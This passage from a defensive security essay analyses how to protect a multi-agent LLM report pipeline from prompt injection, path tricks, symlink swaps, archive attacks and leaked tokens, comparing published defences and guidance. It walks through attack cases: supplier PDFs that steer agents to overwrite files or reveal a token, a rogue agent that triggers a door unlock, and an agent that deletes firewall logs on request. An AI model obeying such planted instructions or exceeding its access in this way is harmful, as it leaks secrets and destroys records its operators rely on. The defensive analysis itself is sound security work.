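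Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies for each set of tools. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which compares several agent defences, left CaMeL out of one benchmark because adding it would have required replacing the core of the defence. The company has only a few tools, so the work would be manageable, but a general assistant with hundreds of tools would require much more work.

### SEAgent: rules about the route that information takes

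Under mandatory access control, a central policy governs what programs may do, and the programs can't change it. Ji, Wu and colleagues apply this idea to agents in a system called SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum the user's request requires, and count messages between agents as actions. The table lists their five types of attack, with an example of each from the pipeline.

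| Type of attack | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection by a malicious user | An employee without access to the token tells the Publisher to reveal it |
| Indirect prompt injection through a tool's result | A supplier's PDF tells the Reader which file to overwrite |
| Poisoning of a database that agents search for background | An outsider plants instructions in an archive the Writer consults |
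| Confused deputy | A misled Writer asks the Publisher to replace the token |
| Unauthorised action by an untrusted agent | A translation agent from an unknown developer calls `save_report` |

SEAgent deals with malicious users by keeping each user's history separate. For the other four, it builds a graph of each request as the agents work. The graph contains the user, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow for each transfer of information.

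Every tool has five fixed labels, which cover what it acts on (local, external or physical things), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. Agents have a label for trustworthiness, and databases have labels for trustworthiness and privacy. Ideally, developers would assign these labels, but in the experiments a language model proposed them and people corrected its mistakes.

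A policy has three parts, which are an action (allow, deny or ask the user), a route through the graph, and conditions on the labels along that route. In outline, SEAgent's policy against indirect prompt injection works like this:

```
action:     deny
route:      tool A -> anything -> tool B
conditions: A returns external, unverified text
            B writes or executes
            B has moderate or high sensitivity
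```

In the pipeline, A is the tool that reads PDFs and B is `save_report`. The text travels from the PDF tool to the Reader, then the Writer, then the Publisher. When the Publisher calls `save_report`, SEAgent finds this route in the graph and blocks the call. The Writer's paraphrasing of the instruction does not change the result, because SEAgent checks the route, not the wording.

SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, so untrusted text may trigger a new tool that the company forgot to label as sensitive. Progent's fail-safe default would block that tool until someone wrote a rule allowing it.

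The next table gives SEAgent's main results. AgentDojo measures how many attacks succeed, API-Bank measures how many tool calls are correct in ordinary tasks, and the travel and mortgage tasks measure how many goals a team of agents achieves.

| Test | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 39.1% | 0% |
| API-Bank, one tool | 70.3% correct | 74.7% correct |
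| API-Bank, two tools | 79.3% correct | 71.3% correct |
| API-Bank, three or more tools | 63.4% correct | 67.9% correct |
| API-Bank with SEAgent's memory, two tools | 74.4% correct | 50.0% correct |
| API-Bank with SEAgent's memory, time for one-tool tasks | 1.8 s | 5.8 s |
| Travel, nine agents | 72.0% of goals | 74.2% of goals |
| Mortgage, five agents | 52.5% of goals | 63.1% of goals |

SEAgent's memory clears the agents' context after each request and restores only the earlier entries that seem relevant. Ji and colleagues describe the overall drop in correctness with memory, from an average of 73.0% to 68.3%, as modest. But the drop in two-tool tasks is large, and such a system matters most for tasks that combine tools.

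SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark, where between 7% and 80% had succeeded without it, depending on the type of attack. These results don't show whether SEAgent is better than Progent, because the two were tested differently. Both papers use AgentDojo, but Shi, He and colleagues excluded two of its attacks, and the agents also differed.

There is much less evidence on multi-agent attacks. Ji and colleagues demonstrated one in AIOS-AutoGen, a version of AutoGen that runs several agents as applications. A search agent from an outside developer had a hidden instruction to broadcast a request to unlock the front door whenever someone searched the web. A trusted agent that controlled the lock obeyed. When SEAgent was in place, it blocked the call to the unlocking tool because the route from the untrusted search agent to that tool matched a policy.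 The researchers used this single case because they lacked a larger benchmark.

The travel and mortgage tests involved no attacks, and Ji and colleagues switched off labelling and enforcement for them because the tools were simulated. The improvement in goals met must therefore come from other parts of SEAgent, probably its memory, which also cut token use by about a third in travel and two-fifths in mortgages. Policy checks took about 6 milliseconds in travel and 3 milliseconds in mortgages.

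### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels that follow information can soon cover most of what an agent handles. If the company labelled `save_report` as moderately sensitive, SEAgent's policy would block every save, because every report the company publishes draws on suppliers' PDFs. The table compares the three designs, using the folder rule for Progent, the path policy for CaMeL and the published policy for SEAgent.

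| File name and its origin | Progent | CaMeL | SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `../keys/token`, from the PDF | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| `september.md`, from the PDF | allows | blocks | blocks |
| `october.md`, from the PDF | allows | blocks | blocks |
| `october.md`, from the company's request | allows | allows | blocks |

CaMeL can allow the last row because it labels each value separately, so it can mark the path as trusted and the draft as untrusted. SEAgent's graph shows only that text from the PDF reached the Publisher before it called `save_report`.

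The company could add a more specific SEAgent policy that allows this route only if the path is exactly `/work/report/october.md`. SEAgent tries specific policies first, and its conditions can include patterns for arguments, so this policy would work like a Progent rule. Asking a person instead brings back approval fatigue. SEAgent also offers to allow the route permanently, but if that exception records only the agents and tools, next month's PDF could use it with a different file name.

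Sometimes no label can separate a good value from a bad one. Ji and colleagues describe a homeowner who asks a CaMeL agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message that substitutes another ID, and the agent gives the attacker access. The researchers present this as a way around CaMeL, but do not mention a policy on the ID. A policy that required a trusted ID would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the homeowner's request, because the daughter's real ID came from the same message. To tell the two IDs apart, the agent would need another source, such as the homeowner's contacts.

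The company's script can avoid this problem by taking the path from its own table of names. If the PDF can still influence which entry the script uses, the table for October should not contain `september.md`.

Labelling a source as trusted is a riskier way to reduce false alarms. SEAgent wrongly blocked two API-Bank tasks because an agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so this would let an attacker's edit reach the health-record and appointment tools.

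A label can also disappear too early. SEAgent's graph doesn't represent individual files, and it starts over with each request. If the Writer saves a draft on Monday and the Publisher reads it on Tuesday, Tuesday's graph shows only the Publisher's reading tool and its fixed label. A developer might label that tool as trusted because it reads local files, and the graph would then not show the PDF's influence. The memory doesn't solve this because it stores earlier requests and tool results, not the history of files on disk. The company should label the tool for reading drafts as untrusted or have its script record the sources of each draft.

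### A permitted file with harmful contents

Rules about file paths don't check what an agent writes to the file, even when they are applied correctly. The Publisher can write false figures to `/work/report/october.md` without breaking any of them. Shi, He and colleagues exclude attacks that affect only an agent's text and attacks that stay within the access the task needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes ways to adapt CaMeL for companies, gives the example of an agent allowed to send email. A planted instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message.

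CaMeL labels data with who may read it, which can prevent some of these leaks. If the Reader takes a paragraph from a confidential contract, the label can restrict that paragraph to company staff. A draft that includes the paragraph inherits the restriction, so a publishing policy can block the draft from the public website. SEAgent has a coarser version, a policy that blocks the email tool after an agent has read highly sensitive personal data, whether or not the message contains any of it.

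The labels don't show whether a statement is true. A supplier can exaggerate its delivery record in a PDF that contains no instructions, and the agents may repeat the claim in a report that the company is entitled to publish. A human editor can at least use the labels to see which sentences rely only on that PDF.

### Testing whether an agent needs each permission

All three designs depend on someone knowing what a task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) proposes creating a new agent for each task and discarding it afterwards. A long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and never deals with outsiders directly. A filter is meant to pass the temporary agent only the data its task needs. The pipeline would create a new Publisher for each report, so an instruction from September's PDFs could not remain in its context in October. The filter's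 rules come partly from a model that learns from earlier results, so the filter can still pass on too much data.

A more direct way to find unnecessary access is to remove a permission and check whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. An attacker who can edit such a file might add a rule that the agent must upload an archive before renaming a function.

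Aletheia uses a language model to translate the file's requests into permissions. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to a particular computer. Aletheia runs the task once with all the permissions, then once with each permission removed in turn. Every run begins from the same starting state, with the upload instruction still in the file. If the program passes its tests both with and without a permission, and removing it actually reduced access, the task did not need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

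It flagged all 314 malicious files in the experiment and three of the 85 benign ones. Testing a benign file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. All the tests used GPT-5.5 and the same small task, renaming a Python function, so other tasks might need permissions that this one didn't.

The result shows that malicious instruction files contain requests for access that a simple task doesn't need. It doesn't show how often coding agents have too much access in ordinary use, because Aletheia keeps the agent's normal permissions fixed and tests only what the file adds. The default settings of Codex and Claude Code are better evidence on that point, because they let commands read almost all of a user's files, even when a task, such as renaming a function, doesn't require the user's login keys.

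The company could apply the same method to its Publisher's normal permissions. Suppose the Publisher has five, including a broad permission to read `/work` that someone added during early testing. The table shows what the company would probably find if it tried to publish the October report repeatedly, removing a different permission each time.

| Permission removed | Access lost | Result | Conclusion |
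| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read everything in `/work` | All of `/work` except the drafts and the token | Report appears | Not needed for this task |
| Read the drafts | None, since `/work` covers them | Report appears | None |
| Read the token | None, since `/work` covers it | Report appears | None |
| Write to `/work/report` | Saving reports | Task fails | Probably needed |
| Connect to the website | Posting reports | Task fails | Probably needed |

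The company would need six runs, one with all five permissions and one for each removal. The rows for the drafts and the token show why Aletheia checks that each removal reduces access. Without that check, the company might conclude that the Publisher doesn't need its token. After removing the broad permission, the company should run the tests again, because removing the permission for the drafts or the token would then reduce access.

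The company should repeat a failed run before concluding that a permission is necessary, since the model may have made a mistake. It should also test rare tasks. If the Publisher corrects an old report once a year, it has to read that report first, and a company that only tests publishing new reports could remove access the Publisher will need later.

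## A three-agent pipeline tested against six harmful hand-offs

The quickest way to build the company's pipeline is to run the Reader, Writer and Publisher under one user account with a shared folder, `/work`, and have each agent tell the next where its file is. When the Writer finishes, it sends the message "the report is in `/work/report/october.md`". The Publisher's tool opens that path and posts the contents.

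The agents share an account, so each can read the token and replace a file with a link. The Publisher opens whatever path the message contains.

### Four accounts and no paths

In a safer design, each agent has its own account. A fourth account runs a small, trusted hand-off program that moves files between the agents and contains no language model. Each agent has an inbox, and the Reader and the Writer also have an outbox.

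| Account | Can read | Can write | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | Its inbox | Its outbox | The model provider |
| Writer | Its inbox | Its outbox | The model provider |
| Publisher | Its inbox and the token | `/work/report` | The model provider and the company's website |
| Hand-off program | Incoming documents and both outboxes | The three inboxes and the log | None |

The hand-off program owns the files in the inboxes, so the agents can read their inputs but can't edit them or change their permissions. The program has no access to the token, because it handles files that outsiders may have written and a fault in it shouldn't expose the pipeline's most valuable secret.

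Only the Publisher's posting tool reads the token, which never enters the model's context. The company can further limit the damage from a leak by using a token that expires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. If the website supports short-lived tokens, the company's script can request a new one for each report, valid for perhaps ten minutes.

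The agents also stop sending each other paths. The Writer leaves its draft in its outbox, and the hand-off program lists that folder itself, copies the draft and gives the copy a random identifier such as `5c20e7d1`. The Publisher's only tool, `publish`, accepts an identifier. The script sets the filename of this month's report in advance, as `october.md`, and the tool does not overwrite existing files. A supplier can still get a path into the text of the draft, but the Publisher has no tool that can open it.

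### Passing an open file instead of a name

The hand-off program could also give the Publisher a file that is already open. Linux lets one process send a file handle to another over a local connection, and the receiver can then use the file even if its own account couldn't open it by name. This is close to the capability Hardy wanted for his compiler.

A handle keeps the kind of access the sender chose when opening the file, so the hand-off program should open the draft for reading only. It should also send a handle to its own copy, which the Writer can't edit. It shouldn't send a handle to a folder, because the Publisher could follow `..` out of it.

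A language model works only with text, so the tool has to keep the handle and give the model an identifier for it. Handles also don't work between computers, and they disappear when the last process holding them exits, so if the Writer finishes on Monday and the Publisher starts on Tuesday, the draft needs a stored identifier. The company can use identifiers for the whole pipeline and add handles where two stages run at the same time on one machine.

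### The hand-off check

Before a file reaches the next agent, the hand-off program runs these steps:

```
function hand_off(sender, receiver):
    entry = the only entry in the sender's outbox
    file  = open entry inside the outbox, following no links
            and without waiting
    if file is not a regular file, or has a second name: refuse
    copy  = the contents of file, in a private folder
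    if file turns out to be longer than LIMIT: stop and refuse
    if copy is not of a type this sender may send: refuse
    id    = a new random identifier
    log time, sender, receiver, sources, canonical path,
        fingerprint of copy, id
    put copy in the receiver's inbox under the name id, read-only
    return id

if any step fails: refuse, and log the failure
```

A regular file is an ordinary file, not a folder, link, device or named pipe. A named pipe looks like a file but carries data between two running programs. A program that opens one for reading can wait forever for another program to open it for writing, so the hand-off program opens the entry "without waiting". A file has a second name if another hard link to it exists somewhere.

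The program opens the file once and then queries the kernel using the open file rather than its name, so replacing the file with a link afterwards has no effect. The Writer could still make the file longer during copying, so the program counts the bytes as it copies instead of relying on the initial size. It checks the file type on its own copy.

Web developers have long faced a similar problem, because strangers upload files to their sites. The *File Upload Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, recommends a list of permitted file types and calls a list of forbidden ones "very dangerous". It warns that uploaders can easily fake a file's declared type and that attackers commonly bypass checks of its signature, the bytes that mark its format. For a Markdown draft, the hand-off program can instead read the whole file and require plain text with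 no embedded scripts. For images, OWASP suggests rewriting the file, which destroys anything an attacker has injected. But the rewriting program has to interpret a possibly hostile file, and OWASP lists flaws in such programs among the threats, so the company should run the program in a sandbox.

Assigning files a new name is also standard advice for uploads. OWASP recommends a random name, and the UK Department for Education's *Handling files* requires developers to ignore the supplied one. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests a table linking the original name to the one the server created if people need the original.

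Archives need an extra step. OWASP advises against accepting ZIP files because they can contain any type of file and attackers have many ways to misuse them. If suppliers insist on sending them, the hand-off program can start a sandbox with an empty folder, no network and a time limit, and unpack the archive there. A link to `/work/keys/token` won't work in that sandbox because the file doesn't exist there. The program then runs each unpacked file through the same check. If it finds a link or another archive, it rejects the whole delivery.

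The size limit has to apply to the unpacked files. For example, a 1 MB archive that expands a thousandfold fills 1 GB of disk but would pass a limit on the archive's own size. The Department for Education also requires a check on the number of files, since a million tiny files can cause trouble without taking much space. The sandbox should stop unpacking as soon as it reaches either limit.

The log records which supplier documents the Reader received for this report and the canonical path of the file the program opened. That path should always be in the sender's outbox, so any other path suggests a fault. None of the agents can write to the log, because an agent with write access could be told to delete it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean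 up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

### Which layer stops which hand-off

Each of the six hand-offs below would cause harm in the quick design. The first four involve names or files from a supplier. In the fifth, a misled Writer that can run commands replaces its draft with a link to the token just after the Publisher's tool has checked the path. In the sixth, the draft is an ordinary Markdown file, but it contains a supplier's false delivery figures and a paragraph from another supplier's confidential contract.

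Each column shows what one layer would do if the company added only that layer to the quick design. The exception is the hand-off check, which also includes the separate accounts, because the Writer could alter the program's copy under a shared account. The text filter refuses any path that contains `..` and any absolute path that doesn't begin with `/work/report`. The provenance rule requires the path to come from the company's request and tracks who may read each piece of text.

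| Hand-off | Text filter | Canonical path check | Confined open | Separate workspaces | Provenance rule | Hand-off check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `../keys/token` | stops | stops | stops | misses | stops | stops |
| `/work/keys/token` | stops | stops | stops | misses | stops | stops |
| `/work/report-private/pay.md` | misses | stops | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| `charts.zip`, containing a link to the token | misses | partly | partly | misses | misses | stops |
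| `october.md`, which becomes a link after the check | misses | misses | stops | partly | misses | stops |
| `october.md`, with harmful contents | misses | misses | misses | misses | partly | misses |

The text filter misses the sibling folder for the same reason the old Filesystem server did. The canonical path check and the confined open both reject absolute paths and would also reject the relative version, `../report-private/pay.md`.

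Separate workspaces don't stop the first two hand-offs because the Publisher's account needs read access to the token. If the posting tool opened the token at startup and then used Landlock to give up access to `/work/keys`, the cells for both hand-offs and for the archive would change to "stops". Separate accounts are enough for the sibling folder because the Publisher doesn't need to open `/work/report-private`.

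At first, the canonical path check tests only the archive's own path, `charts.zip`, which is inside the folder. It can reject the link later, when the Publisher's tool opens the unpacked files one by one. But an archive can contain a link followed by a file whose path runs through that link, and the unpacking program may write outside the folder before the check runs. The confined open has the same gap unless the unpacking program uses it for every entry. The provenance rule misses this hand-off because the company itself asked for `charts.zip` and the path to the token never appears in a tool call.

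The provenance rule also misses the switched link, since the path `october.md` still comes from the company's request. Separate workspaces stop the Writer from placing a link in `/work/report`, but it can still make the switch in its own outbox if the Publisher opens drafts directly there. The confined open blocks the link whenever it appears. The hand-off check prevents the switch from affecting the Publisher, which gets a copy from a folder the Writer can't reach.

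No layer fully stops the harmful contents. The provenance rule can keep the confidential paragraph off the website, but it can't detect a false delivery figure. The draft passes the hand-off check, which only confirms that it is a small text file. Separate workspaces keep the token out of the draft because the Writer can't read the token.

The hand-off check stops five of the six harmful hand-offs. That count overstates the check's own contribution, because its program includes several of the other layers: a confined open to take the file, separate accounts to protect the copy, and assigned identifiers in place of paths.

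### When two layers fail together

The table also shows that the canonical path check stops every hand-off that the text filter stops, so a company that already has the check gains no protection against these six hand-offs by adding the filter. Separate workspaces would help more because they make the switched link harder to carry out, although they stop only one hand-off completely.

The same problem affects estimates of how much two layers protect together. In an illustrative case, an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, and each layer misses 10% of them when tested alone. The number that get past both layers depends on how often the second layer misses attempts that got past the first.

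| Relation between the layers | First layer misses | Second layer also misses | Attempts that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Half of the first layer's misses in common | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| Same path-resolving code, same faults | 100 | 100 | 10% |

In the first row, the second layer misses 10% of the remaining 100, and 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Multiplying the rates is valid only if an attempt that gets past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If the hand-off program and the Publisher's tool call the same function to resolve paths, a path that the function resolves incorrectly passes both. The second layer then adds no protection, and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

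Two checks can fail together even if they share no code. If two correct programs read the permitted folder from the same settings file and someone mistypes it there, both will enforce the wrong folder. In the safer design, the confined open and the separate accounts both depend on the Linux kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could defeat both. But a mistake in how the company's programmers call `openat2` wouldn't change who owns the files, so these two layers are still better than two path checks.

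To find out how independent two layers are, the company should send the same attempts to each layer separately and compare which ones get through. The company can't tell from the two miss rates alone whether the layers miss the same attempts. Even if the combined miss rate really is 1%, it holds only for attempts like the ones in the test.

### The design beside OWASP's list

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December, lists ten risks for AI agents, with real incidents for most of them. The list is based on consultation with experts, so it shows what security specialists worry about but doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

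| OWASP risk | Effect of the safer design |
| --- | --- |
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | A PDF can still mislead an agent, but that agent can reach less |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The Publisher has one tool, which accepts no path |
| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | Each agent has its own account, and only the Publisher has the token |
| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Little |
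| ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution | Code that an agent runs has only that agent's access |
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | Little, unless the company starts new agents for each report |
| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | The hand-off program knows the sender from the outbox |
| ASI08, Cascading Failures | The check stops a bad file, but false figures still pass from agent to agent |
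| ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The log shows an editor the sources, but not whether they are true |
| ASI10, Rogue Agents | The operating system's limits apply whatever the agent tries to do |

None of the titles mentions files or paths. A harmful path would probably count as tool misuse, and the switched link may belong under identity and privilege. *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks*, a blog post from Auth0, which sells identity software, states that the third entry covers confused deputies and changes made between check and use.

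Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrates the third entry with a coding assistant that has a powerful token for GitHub, a site for sharing code. The token slips into the context of a less privileged agent during a hand-off. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and it uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. The company's pipeline could leak its token in the same way if the Publisher's posting tool included the token in an error message and the orchestrator passed that message to the Writer. The tool should therefore return only a fixed code, such as "posted" or "failed", and keep the details in a log that only staff can read.

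For the seventh entry, Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a false agent by copying a real one's description, and the other agents then send the false agent their messages. On a single computer, the operating system prevents this by letting only the Writer's account put files in the Writer's outbox. If the company moved the Writer to another machine, the hand-off program would need cryptographic proof of who sent each file.

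The fourth entry, on the supply chain, is the largest gap. A malicious package inside the Publisher's posting tool would have the token and a connection to the website from the start, and no hand-off check would detect it. Sotiropoulos recommends fixed versions, signed lists of components and sandboxes for outside tools, and the company would have to add those separately.

### The design beside government guidance

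Agencies from five countries wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which one of them, the American cyber security agency CISA (2026), announced on 1 May. The safer design closely follows much of this guidance. The agencies advise developers to separate agents by function, with "strict boundaries and operational controls" on the hand-offs between them, and to apply security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. They also suggest separate roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. An Actuator acts on the outside world, as the company's Publisher does. But the guidance covers hand-offs in a single line and doesn't specify how to check a file, so a company could follow it faithfully and still pass paths as text.

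The agencies warn against making authorisation decisions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow". This is the same problem as the switched link, but over a longer period. The company's script should therefore check at each `publish` call that the Publisher still has permission to post this report.

The design falls short of the guidance in two respects. The agencies recommend human approval before actions where an error could have serious consequences, such as sending data out of the network. Posting to a public website is such an action, so an editor should approve each report. The editor is also the pipeline's only real defence against false figures. The editor would see the full text and the sources from the log, and the approval would apply to the fingerprint of that copy, a short value computed from its contents. If the file changed afterwards, the fingerprint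 would no longer match and the tool would not post it.

The agencies also want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. A Reader that opens confidential contracts doesn't meet that standard. The simplest remedy is to have the hand-off program withhold those contracts, which would also keep the confidential paragraph out of the sixth hand-off.

If several agents run on the same model and read the same PDF, a sentence that misleads one will often mislead the others, so three approvals may be little safer than one. This is a reason for caution about the agencies' suggestions that redundant agents validate each other's outputs and that several agents approve actions of moderate risk. An ordinary program that checks the file makes a better second layer because it fails for different reasons.

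In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to interrupt or halt agents. The hand-off program is a convenient place for both. If staff stop the program, no more files can pass between the agents, but staff would also have to stop the Publisher to keep it from posting a draft it already has.

### Delay, broken workflows and upkeep

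Most steps add little delay. Copying and checking a short text file should take a few milliseconds, which is unnoticeable beside a model's response time. Archives take longer because each needs a new sandbox. At the start-up times Wang and Zheng measured, ten archives would add about 3 seconds in Docker and less than a tenth of a second in Sandlock, plus unpacking time. The editor's approval takes far longer, since reading a report properly may take ten minutes and the report may wait overnight first.

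Wrong refusals are a larger problem than speed. The company's 40 incoming documents, the Reader's notes and the Writer's draft require 42 checks for one report. If the check wrongly refused 2% of harmless files, and these mistakes were independent, 57% of reports would have at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.98^42). At a rate of 0.1%, the share would fall to about 4%. These rates are illustrative too, but the large difference in results is why the company should tune the rules on its suppliers' real documents before using the check. If the report doesn't depend on a refused document, the script can also continue without it and list it for the editor.

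The design also makes some routine tasks harder. A report that refers to `images/chart.png` loses its picture when the hand-off program renames the file, so the program has to pass the files on together and update the references. If the Publisher notices a broken table, it can't fix the draft and has to send it back to the Writer. The Writer can't look up last month's report unless the hand-off program supplies a read-only copy. Correcting a published report takes a separate procedure, because `publish` won't overwrite a file. These problems can all be solved, but until someone builds the solutions, staff will be tempted to restore the shared folder.

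The company also has to maintain four accounts, their permissions, the list of file types, the unpacking software and a growing log. It should rerun the six hand-offs after every change, with a harmless marker file in place of the token. It should also run them against each layer alone, with the others switched off. Otherwise a strong layer can hide a broken one until the strong layer fails too.

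Exceptions will also accumulate. When a supplier sends a new format, someone may add it to the list of permitted types and leave it there for years. The agencies recommend expiry dates for permissions that one agent delegates to another. The company could apply the same rule here, ending each exception after a month unless someone renews it.
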